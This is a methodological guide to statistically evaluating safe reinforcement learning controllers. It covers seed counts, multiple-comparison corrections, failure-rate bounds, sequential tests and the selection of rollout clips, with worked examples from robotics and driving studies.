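Teams often give both methods the same training seeds, such as 0 to 9. This is good record-keeping, but it seldom makes the comparison more precise. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* found that two runs of the same method had almost uncorrelated scores even when they started from the same network, and runs of two different methods have less in common than that.

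Analyzing the runs as pairs can make the comparison less precise. With five pairs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, compared with 2.31 for two separate groups of five with equal spread. The paired interval is therefore about 20% wider if the pairs are uncorrelated, and it is narrower only if the correlation exceeds about 0.3. A test that treats the groups as independent is the better default. Pairing test episodes by layout is different because both controllers are tested on the same layout.

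Testing many pairs of methods creates false positives. Eight methods form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce an average of 1.4 significant differences per task, or about 11 over eight tasks. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 28 tests would need a p-value below 0.0018. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect. For a difference of one standard deviation, correcting for four comparisons increases the number of runs needed per method from 17 to about 24.

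The team can limit this problem by naming a few comparisons in advance, such as the new method against its closest baseline, and treating the rest as exploratory. Testing at every point of a training curve also involves many comparisons. Colas and colleagues suggest setting a rule beforehand, such as requiring at least 50 of the last 100 points to differ, and adjusting the significance threshold to match.

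### Runs that go wrong

The most important difference between two methods may be how often their training runs go badly wrong, rather than their average results. Suppose a method usually produces safe controllers, but 10% of its training runs go badly wrong. The chance that five seeds include no bad run is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

| Training runs | No bad run if 5% go wrong | If 10% go wrong | If 20% go wrong |
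|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 1% |

If all five runs are good, their results will be close together, so the confidence interval will be narrow and won't reflect the failures that were missed. If 10% of runs go wrong, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run. To distinguish a method with a 10% rate of bad runs from one with a 30% rate, with 80% power, takes about 62 runs of each.

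Some ways of summarizing runs leave out bad runs that did occur. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of results and averages the rest. One extraordinary score can greatly change the plain mean, while the median depends on only one or two results in the middle. The interquartile mean uses half of the results and is less affected by extremes than the plain mean, so it is a sensible summary of typical reward when runs are few.

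Extreme costs may be what the evaluator most needs to know. If eight runs end with a cost of 10 and two with a cost of 200, the interquartile mean and the median are both 10, comfortably within a budget of 25, but the plain mean is 48, well over it.

Pooling tasks can even hide a method that is unsafe in every run on one task. With ten runs on each of eight tasks, the interquartile mean drops the 20 highest of the 80 costs, which could include all ten runs from the unsafe task. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended plotting the share of runs above each score. The same plot for cost would show both typical and high-cost runs. At a minimum, a safety table should give the mean cost, the number of runs over budget and the cost of the worst run.

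### A driving method that helped on one level

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, a preprint from September 2026, Tetteh and Fleming compared two training methods at three levels of difficulty and repeated some of their training. They tested whether CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, could make a simulated car safer. During training, CLIP scored images of the road against descriptions of safe and unsafe driving, and the car received a small bonus when the images matched the safe ones. The baseline was PPO-Lagrangian without the bonus. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the budget.

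| Level | Runs per method | Catastrophes, baseline | Catastrophes, with CLIP | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 | −21.8 to −3.2 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples whole training runs and keeps each run's 50 test episodes together. The training run is the right unit to resample for a claim about a method. Treating the 500 episodes per method on Hard as independent would give an interval of about −17.5 to −6.9, little more than half as wide.

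Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with ten runs, and more so with three. A rough conversion to t-intervals gives −23 to −2 on Hard and −7 to +45 on Easy, so the harm on Easy is less certain than it appears in the table. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that an exact test on three runs per method cannot establish this harm. They also tested a second simulator, so there were four comparisons in which the method could have shown a significant benefit. With a Bonferroni correction for all four, the t-interval on Hard would run from about −26 to +2 and include zero.

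On Medium, the interval for CLIP runs from 17% to 40% of episodes ending in catastrophe, compared with 26% for the baseline. CLIP could therefore have lowered the catastrophe rate, raised it or had no effect, so the result is reported as "no detectable change".

Tetteh and Fleming then retrained the CLIP method with the same settings and five seeds per level. The catastrophe rates of the two sets of runs differed by 7.5 points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard. On the four Hard seeds that both sets used, the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the benefit they had reported. Reusing the seed numbers did not reproduce the results, so matching the seeds does not strengthen the paper's finding that nine of ten "matched" seeds improved on Hard.

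An 11.5-point difference is not surprising, however. The interval on Hard implies that the catastrophe rates of single runs have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the difference between two groups of four identically configured runs has a standard error of about 8 points. With that much variation, ten runs per method gave a little over a 60% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12 points, and 80% power would have required about 15 runs per method.

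Part of the benefit may have come from cars that did very little. On Hard, 28.6% of episodes with the CLIP method had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. None of those episodes can be a catastrophe. Among the remaining episodes, the catastrophe rate was about 27% with CLIP and 33% without, so the difference falls from 12 points to six. This comparison isn't fair either, since the cars may have held back in the most dangerous traffic, but it shows that inactivity could account for about half of the original difference. Average return on Hard improved from −653 to −468 with CLIP, so the CLIP controllers were not simply worse at the task.

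Two other wordings of the descriptions also gave lower catastrophe rates on Hard, 22.2% and 20.4%. These results are weaker evidence than they appear because all three versions are compared with the same ten baseline runs. If those runs had an unusually high catastrophe rate by chance, every version would look good by comparison.

### Where the test episodes came from

The driving tests used scenarios from the training pool. The software divides each test seed by the size of that pool, 10,000, and uses the remainder, so seeds 10000 to 10049 gave scenarios 0 to 49. Tetteh and Fleming did not record which scenarios training had used. Each run included at least 1,000 episodes, so if training picked scenarios at random, each test scenario had at least about a one in ten chance of having appeared. Both methods used the same pool, so the overlap need not favor either one, but it means the results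 do not show how either method drives on new roads.

The test procedure may also have affected which level showed a benefit. An earlier version used 20 episodes per run, a pool of 100 scenarios and one simulator that carried over its internal state between episodes. In that version, the catastrophe rate on Medium fell from 41% to 26% with CLIP, while the rate on Hard barely changed, from 28.3% to 26.7%. The final version used fixed traffic and a new simulator for each episode, and the benefit appeared on Hard instead. The controllers and the number of Hard seeds also changed between versions, so the cause of the shift is unclear.

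In the second simulator, Bullet Safety-Gym, seeds did not fix the starting state, so the two methods could not be tested on the same episodes. Tetteh and Fleming used 200 random episodes per run to reduce the noise, and found catastrophe rates of 13.2% for the baseline and 12.7% with CLIP. Three of the six runs per method had trained for a million steps and three for two million, so the spread across runs mixes the effect of the seed with the effect of longer training.

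A separate racing task shows that the choice of baseline can matter more than the number of seeds. One version of the CLIP method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, which looked worse than the 2.5% of a baseline with similar training settings but much better than the 18.3% of a baseline with different settings. The baseline with similar settings had only two runs. None of the controllers examined for task progress completed the first of the track's seven stages, so Tetteh and Fleming do not treat any of these rates as evidence about safe driving.

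They also ran eight permutation tests on training results from this task, with three or five runs per group. Six tests gave the smallest p-value possible for their group sizes when each run's result was averaged over the last ten rounds of training, but only three did when the result came from the final round alone. A Bonferroni correction for eight tests would lower the threshold to 0.006, and none of the tests could have passed it because the smallest p-value any of them could produce was 1/56, or 0.018.

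### When more seeds are worth the cost

Advice to use 20 seeds may be impractical in a slow simulator, though it is easy to follow in a fast one. A run on the Hard driving level took an average of 4.7 hours for the baseline and 5.8 with CLIP, so going from ten runs of each to 15 would take about 53 more hours of GPU time. On the racing task, one run of each method took about 40 hours together, so 17 of each would take roughly 675. In CRAX, a PPO run on the robot-arm task took 13 minutes, and 34 runs would finish in under eight hours.

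Detecting a large difference between two methods takes few training runs. On Humanoid Velocity in CRAX, unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 1,153 and PPO-Lagrangian had 12. Three runs of each would very probably be enough to show which method has the lower cost, but they would not show how often PPO-Lagrangian's training goes wrong.

Very small differences may not be worth pursuing. On Point Goal, a difference of 0.2 in average cost determined whether FOCOPS or PPO-Lagrangian ranked higher. The half-width at ten seeds was roughly 5% of the mean on that task, so confirming the difference would take more than 1,000 runs per method. It would be more sensible to say that both methods had an average cost of about 25 and compare them on reward.

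More seeds cannot fix an unfair comparison. In CRAX, the default clipping setting held back three methods, and running 100 seeds would only have measured that setting's effect more precisely. More seeds also don't show that a result holds on other tasks. To test whether CLIP makes driving safer in general, more runs on Easy, where the method appeared to do harm, would be more useful than another 50 hours on Hard.

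When a team can run an expensive system only three to five times, it can still publish every run's reward and cost, with an interval for the difference between methods. If that interval includes both a useful improvement and a serious harm, the team should not rank the methods.

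## Counting failures of a trained controller

The number of failures in test episodes is the most direct evidence of how often one trained controller fails, but people often read too much into it, especially when it is zero.

The evaluator can turn the count into a bound on the failure rate only if they keep the controller fixed, define failure beforehand, and draw the episodes independently from a stated distribution of starting states and disturbances. For the car, the program that places the goal and the hazards defines that distribution. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) similarly defines a robot's performance as an average over a distribution of environments that might differ in objects, lighting and positions.

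Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, apply this idea to controllers for a vertical farm. They draw independent scenarios, each fixing the system's unknown properties, current state and future disturbances, and count those in which the controller breaks a constraint. The method works for any controller that acts only on past information, however complicated. The guarantee applies to scenarios drawn from their model, so it depends on the model being right.

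### When no episode fails

Suppose the car completes 100 episodes without a collision. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n episodes with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

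| Episodes, none failing | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

After 100 episodes without a failure, the evaluator can report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3.0%. A controller with a higher rate would complete 100 failure-free episodes less than 5% of the time. The evaluator needs 29,956 failure-free episodes to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

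These rates are per episode, so what counts as low depends on how much the controller will be used. At a failure rate of 3%, a car that drives 50 such episodes a day has a 78% chance of at least one failure each day. At 0.3%, the chance is 14%.

Some papers report a slightly looser limit for the same data. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives 83.2% as the lower limit on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, which corresponds to a failure rate of up to 16.8%. Its interval is two-sided and allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the table puts the whole 5% at the upper end. Either is acceptable if the evaluator states which one was used. The one-sided bound suits a safety claim, which only needs an upper limit on the failure rate.

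A controller must be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 episodes without a failure. A controller that fails in 0.5% of episodes meets the target but has only a 22% chance of passing this test. Even a controller that fails in 0.1% of episodes has a 74% chance. A team that expects an occasional failure should plan a longer test that allows some failures.

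### When some episodes fail

The Clopper–Pearson bound, named after two statisticians, extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. If k of n episodes fail, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{\,n-i}=0.05 .$$

Suppose the car collides in two of 100 episodes. If the true collision rate were 5%, there would be a 12% chance of two or fewer collisions, so the data do not rule out 5%. At a true rate of 6.2%, that chance falls to 5%, so the 95% upper bound is 6.2%, about three times the observed rate. One collision would give a bound of 4.7%, and six would give 11.5%. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) gives the bound for k collisions in n episodes.

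Each failure increases the number of episodes needed to show that the failure rate is low. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 episodes if none fail, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail. The evaluator has to choose one of these plans before the test.

If the team retrains the controller after a failure, the count starts again. The retrained version is a different controller, and it may fail in situations that the old one handled. Combining 99 clean episodes from the old version with the new version's successful repeat of the failed episode would not be a test of either controller.

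### Episodes that are not independent

Running the same layout several times can make a test look larger than it is. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 random layouts ten times each and sees no failures. If the layout alone determines whether the car collides, the nine repeats of each layout add no information, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.0%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent episodes would give.

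A safe way to analyze this test is to count the layouts in which the car failed at least once. The car failed in none of the 100 layouts, so the share of layouts that would produce any failure in ten attempts is at most 3.0%. The failure rate of a single attempt cannot be higher than that share, so it is also at most 3.0%.

Trials can also depend on each other when the simulator does not reset between them. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, robots carry out a series of jobs, each starting from the state the last one left. A dropped part could make several later jobs fail. The paper recommends treating the whole series as one observation or using an analysis that accounts for the dependence between jobs. It also warns that the usual statistical corrections can be unreliable with only a few series.

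### Comparing two controllers

Suppose controller A collides in two of 100 episodes and controller B in six of 100. This is weak evidence that B is worse, even though B has three times as many collisions. By Fisher's exact test, two controllers with equal collision rates would split eight collisions at least this unevenly about 28% of the time. An approximate 95% interval for B's collision rate minus A's runs from −2 to +11 percentage points.

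If the true rates were 2% and 6%, Fisher's test would need roughly 420 episodes per controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Success rates near the middle of the scale are also hard to distinguish. Gao and colleagues report that distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials per controller.

Testing controllers A and B on the same episodes can help, because the evaluator can set aside the episodes where both succeeded or both failed and count only those where one failed. If the controllers are equally safe, the failure in each of these episodes is equally likely to be A's or B's. The exact version of McNemar's test compares the observed split with these even odds.

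| Outcome in 100 shared episodes | B also fails wherever A does | A and B never fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 2 | 0 |
| Only A fails | 0 | 2 |
| Only B fails | 4 | 6 |
| Neither fails | 94 | 92 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.125 | 0.29 |

Both columns have the same totals, two failures for A and six for B. When the failures overlap as much as possible, the evidence against B is stronger but still not significant at the 5% level. Significance would require at least six episodes in which only B failed and none in which only A failed. With the same overlap and failure rates, about 200 shared episodes would give an 80% chance of a significant result. Using separate episodes would require 420 for each controller to give the same chance.

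The benefit of matching trials depends on how often the two controllers get different results, which the evaluator usually doesn't know in advance. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, calculates that detecting a difference of 20 points takes 57 matched pairs of trials, assuming the controllers disagree in 30% of pairs. He says the literature does not report this rate. With the same formula, the number of pairs falls to 37 if they disagree in 20% of pairs and rises to 96 if they disagree in half. A short pilot test can estimate the rate, as long as its episodes do not also count toward the final result.

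### Pooling several controllers

Pooling the tests of controllers trained with different seeds hides the differences between them, and it also makes the result look more precise than it is. In the earlier example of five controllers, suppose that four have no failures in 100 test episodes each and the fifth has 50. The standard formula for a proportion gives the pooled rate of 10% a margin of error of

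$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{500}}\approx 2.6\ \text{percentage points}.$$

Pooling the results gives a failure rate between about 7% and 13%, but the first four controllers each have an upper bound of 3.0%, and the fifth has a two-sided interval of 40% to 60%. Any of the first four would be far safer to use than the pooled figure suggests, and the fifth would be much more dangerous.

If someone will use one of these controllers, the evaluator should report a separate failure count and bound for each. If the report makes claims about all five at once, a Bonferroni correction raises the bound for 100 episodes without a failure from 3.0% to 4.5%. A team that chooses a controller because it had no failures still has to test it on new episodes.

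For a claim about the training method, the average of 10% is a reasonable but very uncertain estimate of how often a controller from a new training run would fail. Bootstrapping over whole training runs gives an interval from 0% to 30%, which is probably too narrow with only five runs. The share of runs that go wrong is even less certain, because one bad run in five is compatible with a true share anywhere between 0.5% and 72%.

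*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) also counts whole training runs. It tests systems in which language models set up a robot's training problem, and each trial includes both generating the problem and training the robot. The paper runs ten trials for each method and task, and gives an interval for every possible number of successes. For ten successes out of ten, the interval for the success rate is 72% to 100%, so more than a quarter of future attempts could still fail.

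### Stopping when the count looks good

All the bounds above assume that the number of episodes does not depend on the results. An evaluator who restarts the count after each failure and stops after 100 clean episodes in a row will eventually get such a streak from almost any controller. A controller that fails in 5% of episodes will produce one after about 3,400 episodes on average, and the evaluator would then report a failure rate of at most 3.0%.

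An evaluator who counts every failure can still get a misleading result by choosing when to stop based on the results. Suppose the team wants to show a failure rate below 1%. It plans to stop and declare a pass after 299 episodes if there have been no failures, after 473 if there has been one, or after 628 if there have been two. Each of these tests has an error rate of at most 5% on its own. But a controller with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first check, a further 2.6% at the second and a further 1.8% at the third. The overall chance of wrongly passing is over 9%, and more checks would raise it further.

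The same problem affects comparisons. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, simulated evaluators who applied a standard test designed for a fixed number of trials after every trial and stopped as soon as it showed a difference. Their false positive rate exceeded the intended 5%.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

Sequential tests let the evaluator check results as they arrive without raising the error rate. A simple test for one controller keeps a running score that starts at 1. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the evaluator might multiply the score by 0.998/0.99 after each clean episode and by 0.2 after each failure. These factors come from comparing the 0.2% failure rate the team hopes for with the 1% limit. The evaluator can declare success as soon as the score reaches 20.

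If the true rate is 1% or more, the score does not grow on average, however many episodes are run. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%, by Ville's inequality.

| Failures in the test | Episodes needed with one fixed plan | Episodes needed with a check after every episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |

The evaluator has to pick one row of the middle column in advance, but can use any row of the last column. This flexibility requires about a quarter more episodes in each case. The team also has to choose the hoped-for rate before starting.

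Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use the same principle to compare two controllers. If r₀ and r₁ are the scores of the old and new controllers in the latest pair of trials, on a scale from 0 to 1, the evidence X that the new one is better changes by

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\,\big[1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\big].$$

The test stops when X reaches 20. The weight ξ, between 0 and 1, determines how much each result changes X, and the method adjusts it using earlier trials only. Suppose ξ stays at 0.5 and each trial is a success or a failure. When only the new controller succeeds, X is multiplied by 1.5. When only the old one succeeds, X is halved, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The new controller then needs eight wins to reach 20 if it never loses, or ten if it loses once.

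The 5% limits how often the test approves a new controller that is no better than the old one. It is not the probability that an approved controller is no better, although the paper's theorem describes it that way. That probability also depends on how many of the controllers a team tests are real improvements.

### How many trials sequential tests save

In 2025, Snyder and colleagues published STEP, a sequential test that requires the evaluator to set a maximum number of trials. Before testing begins, STEP calculates which combinations of successes would justify stopping after each trial, spreading the permitted error evenly across the trials. They report that it needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

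Sequential tests save the most trials when the controllers are clearly different. In one experiment, an earlier and a later version of the same controller each tried to fold a towel with two robot arms 50 times. The earlier version succeeded in 56% of trials and the later one in 92%. The sequential tests would have reached a decision after 17 to 23 trials of each. When two controllers placed a carrot on a plate with success rates of 68% and 76%, none of the tests had reached a decision after 100 trials of each.

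Detecting a difference between the rates of two rare events also takes many trials. On a simulated cube-stacking task, one controller never succeeded and the other succeeded in 3% of 500 trials. With a permitted error of 1%, STEP needed 225 trials of each controller to tell them apart, and the two older sequential tests needed 329 and 417. The same calculation would apply to two controllers with failure rates of 0% and 3%.

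Snyder and colleagues (2026) re-analyzed an earlier set of robot trials with several sequential tests. The table shows how many fewer trials these tests needed than the fixed 200 simulated and 50 physical trials per controller and task.

| Type of score | Simulated trials saved | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 25–35% | 16–25% |
| Partial credit for steps completed | about 70% | about 45% |

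These percentages depend on the size of the original experiment, which the paper calls arbitrary for the physical trials. If the earlier team had planned only 20 trials per task, there would have been far fewer to save.

Partial credit separates controllers in fewer trials because each trial gives more information than success or failure alone. On a simulated task with vegetables, the new method needed 38 trials per controller with partial credit, while STEP needed 154 with only success or failure. But a controller that completes more steps on average might also collide more often, so comparing progress does not replace testing for collisions. An evaluator could use a graded safety measure, such as the depth of the worst violation, but this would compare average depth and would not bound the failure rate.

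Snyder and colleagues also compared controllers trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms. On HalfCheetah, the test needed only eight trials to separate a PPO controller from a DDPG controller. If each algorithm was represented by one trained controller, as the wording suggests, the result shows which of those two controllers is better, and other training seeds could reverse it. Like the fixed-size tests, these methods require independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* makes the same point about its connected jobs.

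### Recommendations from robotics

People who test physical robots can seldom run more than a few dozen trials, so they have thought carefully about how to use them. Abuelsamen found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands reported how many trials were run. Among the 39 that gave a figure for each task or condition on a physical robot, the median was 15 trials and the most common number was 10.

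Current recommendations are more demanding. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on procedure and sets no minimum. The TRI LBM Team (2025) ran blind, randomized trials for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, and Abuelsamen reports the numbers they used. In *RoboLab*, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) note that ten episodes per task leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%.

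| Source | Trials per controller and task | Failure bound if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| TRI LBM Team | 50 physical | 5.8% |
| TRI LBM Team | 200 simulated | 1.5% |
| Abuelsamen | 100 physical | 3.0% |
| Abuelsamen | 200 simulated | 1.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | at least 100 simulated | 3.0% |

The last column shows why these trial counts are too small for most safety claims. They were chosen to measure how often a robot succeeds. Abuelsamen's 100 trials, for example, are enough to estimate a success rate to within about ten percentage points. But a robot that completes 200 simulated trials without hurting anyone could still have a failure rate of 1.5%.

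Kress-Gazit and colleagues' advice on procedure is more useful here, and they say it applies to simulation as well. They recommend writing detailed success criteria before the test and having someone who didn't write them score the results, which helps expose ambiguities. In one of their examples, three researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on a table. Two judged the attempt a failure and one judged it a success. A simulator avoids this disagreement only if its success rule covers the case, so somebody still has to decide whether a tipped cup counts as a failure.

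They also recommend reporting counts instead of percentages alone. In their pancake-flipping test, one controller succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). Their analysis gives an 11% probability that the second controller is actually better. With ten times as many attempts and the same percentages, the first would clearly be better.

Matching the starting conditions is much easier in a simulator, provided that the evaluation seed controls them. On a physical robot, evaluators have to line up objects using marks or overlaid images, and conditions can still change. One of the shirt-folding controllers succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from a set of starting positions. After the researchers reorganized the lab, it failed in all eight new attempts from the same positions. Because the positions were the same, the researchers could suspect the reorganization.

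Testing controllers in random or alternating order helps keep gradual changes, such as fading daylight or wear on the robot, from biasing physical tests. The order matters less in a simulator that fully resets before each episode. If the simulator carries anything over between episodes, the evaluator should fix that first. In any case, the evaluator should run every controller on the same software version.

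Blinding means that the person scoring the trials does not know which controller is running. It is unnecessary when a program records collisions automatically, but it still matters if people label videos, settle borderline cases or decide which crashed episodes to exclude. The evaluator can give the recordings neutral file names, shuffle them and reveal which controller produced each one only after the labels are finished.

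### If simulated episodes are cheap

A team with a fast simulator can often run a great many episodes. CRAX's PPO run covered 500 million time steps in 13 minutes. At that speed, the 29,956 episodes needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take less than a minute, at 1,000 steps each. With a simulator this fast, there is little reason to stop at 100 episodes, and sequential tests save almost no time.

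If a million independent episodes produced no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability would be about 3 in a million. That is strong evidence about one controller in the situations the simulator generates, but it is no evidence about other situations and almost none about the controller that another training seed would produce.

Extra test episodes can do little to make a comparison of methods more precise when there are few training runs. Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to choose practice levels for a survival game, with 1,024 test episodes per run but only three training runs of each method. The average returns were 44.5 and 44.6, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.8 to 3.6.

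## Watching and plotting rollouts

A failure count shows how often a controller fails, but not how it fails or whether its successful episodes are as good as they look. Watching and plotting individual episodes can help with both, if the evaluator picks the episodes fairly and checks any suspicion against the rest of the data.

### What totals hide

On the hardest version of Spider Lift in CRAX, where the six-legged robot is allowed only two feet on the ground, five constrained methods have average rewards between 0.0 and 0.1 and average costs between 1.1 and 1.6. The robot may be balancing in place on two feet, or it may be toppling in the first few steps, which ends the episode. Either would explain these averages, and a clip from each controller would show which happened.

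A controller can also exploit a fault in the simulator. Tomilin and colleagues end an episode if Point, a ball-shaped robot, leaves a narrow range of heights, in case the physics launches it off the ground. A controller that learned to launch the robot would end its episodes early and stop adding cost, so its total cost might look safe. They do not report that any controller did this, but someone watching the rollouts would notice it immediately.

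Sometimes the robot completes the task in a way the designer did not intend. In Point Push, only contact between the robot and a hazard adds cost, and the block can pass through hazards, so the robot can steer around a hazard while pushing the block straight through it. If the hazards stand for people and the block for a heavy crate, a cost of zero would be misleading.

Near misses don't add to the totals either. A car that passes 1 centimeter from a hazard ten times in an episode has the same cost as one that never comes within a meter.

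### Turning a suspicion into a count

A clip shows that a behavior can happen. To find out how often, the evaluator has to define the behavior precisely enough for a program to detect it, then check every recorded episode.

| Suspicion | Quantity to compute for every episode |
|---|---|
| The car hardly moves | Distance travelled and number of goals reached |
| The robot exploits a simulator fault | Greatest height and speed, and deepest overlap between solid objects |
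| The robot takes an unintended route | Number of arrivals that crossed a forbidden line or skipped a checkpoint |
| The car keeps passing close to hazards | Number of separate approaches closer than a set distance |

If the car travels at 0.5 meters per second and can brake at 2.5 meters per second squared, it needs 0.5²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.05 meters to stop, so 5 centimeters is a sensible limit for a near miss. The program should count another near miss only after the car has moved well clear, perhaps beyond 10 centimeters. Otherwise, a car that wobbles around the 5-centimeter line could register dozens in one pass.

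Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a search tool for recorded behavior. The user chooses from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The software translates these choices into temporal logic, a formal language for describing events over time, and returns the clips that match. One of their test controllers played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They noticed that the frog sometimes hopped backward for no apparent reason. A user could look for this with the query

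$$\mathbf F\,(\text{action is down}\ \wedge\ \text{road ahead is free}),$$

where **F** means "at some point in the clip" and ∧ means "and". In a debugging study, people with some knowledge of AI did better with this tool than with a fixed set of clips, and they used it to reject some of their own theories as well as confirm others. The tool returns examples, so an evaluator who wants a rate still has to count the matching episodes and divide by the total.

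If the suspicion came from a few clips, the count should exclude them, for the same reason that a selected controller needs to be tested on new episodes.

### Choosing which episodes to show

A few random clips can easily miss a common failure. The earlier formula for failure-free episodes gives these figures:

| Failure rate | Three clips, no failure | Ten clips, no failure | Clips needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
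|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

Clips chosen because they look good are even weaker evidence, since a terrible controller can also produce a video of three successes. Over ten episodes, a controller that fails 20% of the time will almost always produce at least three clean clips, and one that fails 80% of the time will do so in about a third of such sets.

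Sorting episodes by cost finds failures much faster than watching random clips. Suppose a controller fails in 1% of episodes and each failure has a high cost. The highest-cost episode out of 100 will show a failure 63% of the time, while a set of ten random clips will include one 10% of the time. However, sorting only finds failures that raise the cost, so random clips are still necessary to find problems the designer didn't think to penalize.

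For five training seeds with 100 test episodes each, a reasonable rule would be to show these episodes from every controller:

- two at random, using episode numbers drawn before the test
- the one with a cost closest to that controller's median, taking the lowest evaluation seed if several tie
- the one with the highest cost

This gives 20 clips. A 1,000-step episode lasts 8 seconds for CRAX's Point robot, so watching all 20 would take less than three minutes. If one of the five controllers is dangerous and the team shows clips from only one controller, chosen at random, there is an 80% chance that the clips will leave out the dangerous one.

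The caption should state the rule used to select the clips, and each clip should be labeled with its training seed, its cost and the reason it was included. Without those labels, viewers may assume the clips are typical. If every controller fails in 5% of episodes, nearly all of the five highest-cost clips will show a failure, so failures will appear in about a quarter of the 20 clips, five times the true rate.

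### How well people judge controllers from clips

In experiments on how people judge controllers from short clips, the choice of clips has strongly affected the answers. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, tested an algorithm that picks out the moments when a controller's choice matters most. It scores each state s by

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where Q(s, a) is the future reward that the controller predicts after taking action a. A large gap means that a wrong move would be expensive. The algorithm ran 50 simulated games and kept the five highest-scoring moments, each in a clip of 40 game states.

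The controllers had trained on 200, 400 or 2,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826, respectively. Forty people watched clips of two controllers at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus if they picked the better one. Each person made this choice with highlights, with random clips and with the first five clips of play.

The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with highlights as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. At the first ratio, if people chose correctly 50% of the time with the first clips, they would choose correctly 92% of the time with highlights. The first clips, which are much like what an evaluator sees by watching only the start of a run, were especially misleading when the controllers differed most, possibly because the best one took more risks early in the game.

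A second experiment, with 48 people, added a version that avoids filling the summary with similar moments. In this version, a new clip has to beat only the most similar clip already in the summary. This helped people tell apart the two weakest controllers, which were the most alike, but made no clear difference for the other pairs. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also selects for variety. It adds fades around each highlight because viewers sometimes could not tell which part of a clip to notice.

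People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When people in the first experiment compared the middle controller with the best one, they chose correctly more often with highlights than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a short summary leaves out.

Researchers still use highlights as a point of comparison, as in the user study for *From Actions to Words* (2025), but the method has weaknesses for safety work. It relies on the controller's own predictions. If those predictions don't reflect the danger of a hazard, the importance score there may be low and the summary may omit the worst moment. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak controller's predictions may miss important states, and warn that the score may make little sense when there are many possible actions, as with a car's continuous wheel commands. Selecting clips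 by recorded cost avoids both problems.

Highlights were much less useful for comparing controllers that were all fairly good. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, showed 74 people clips of three Frogger controllers with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw separate highlights for each controller often failed to pick the better one. Several described the best controller as indecisive, apparently because of one clip where the frog jumped back and forth between logs.

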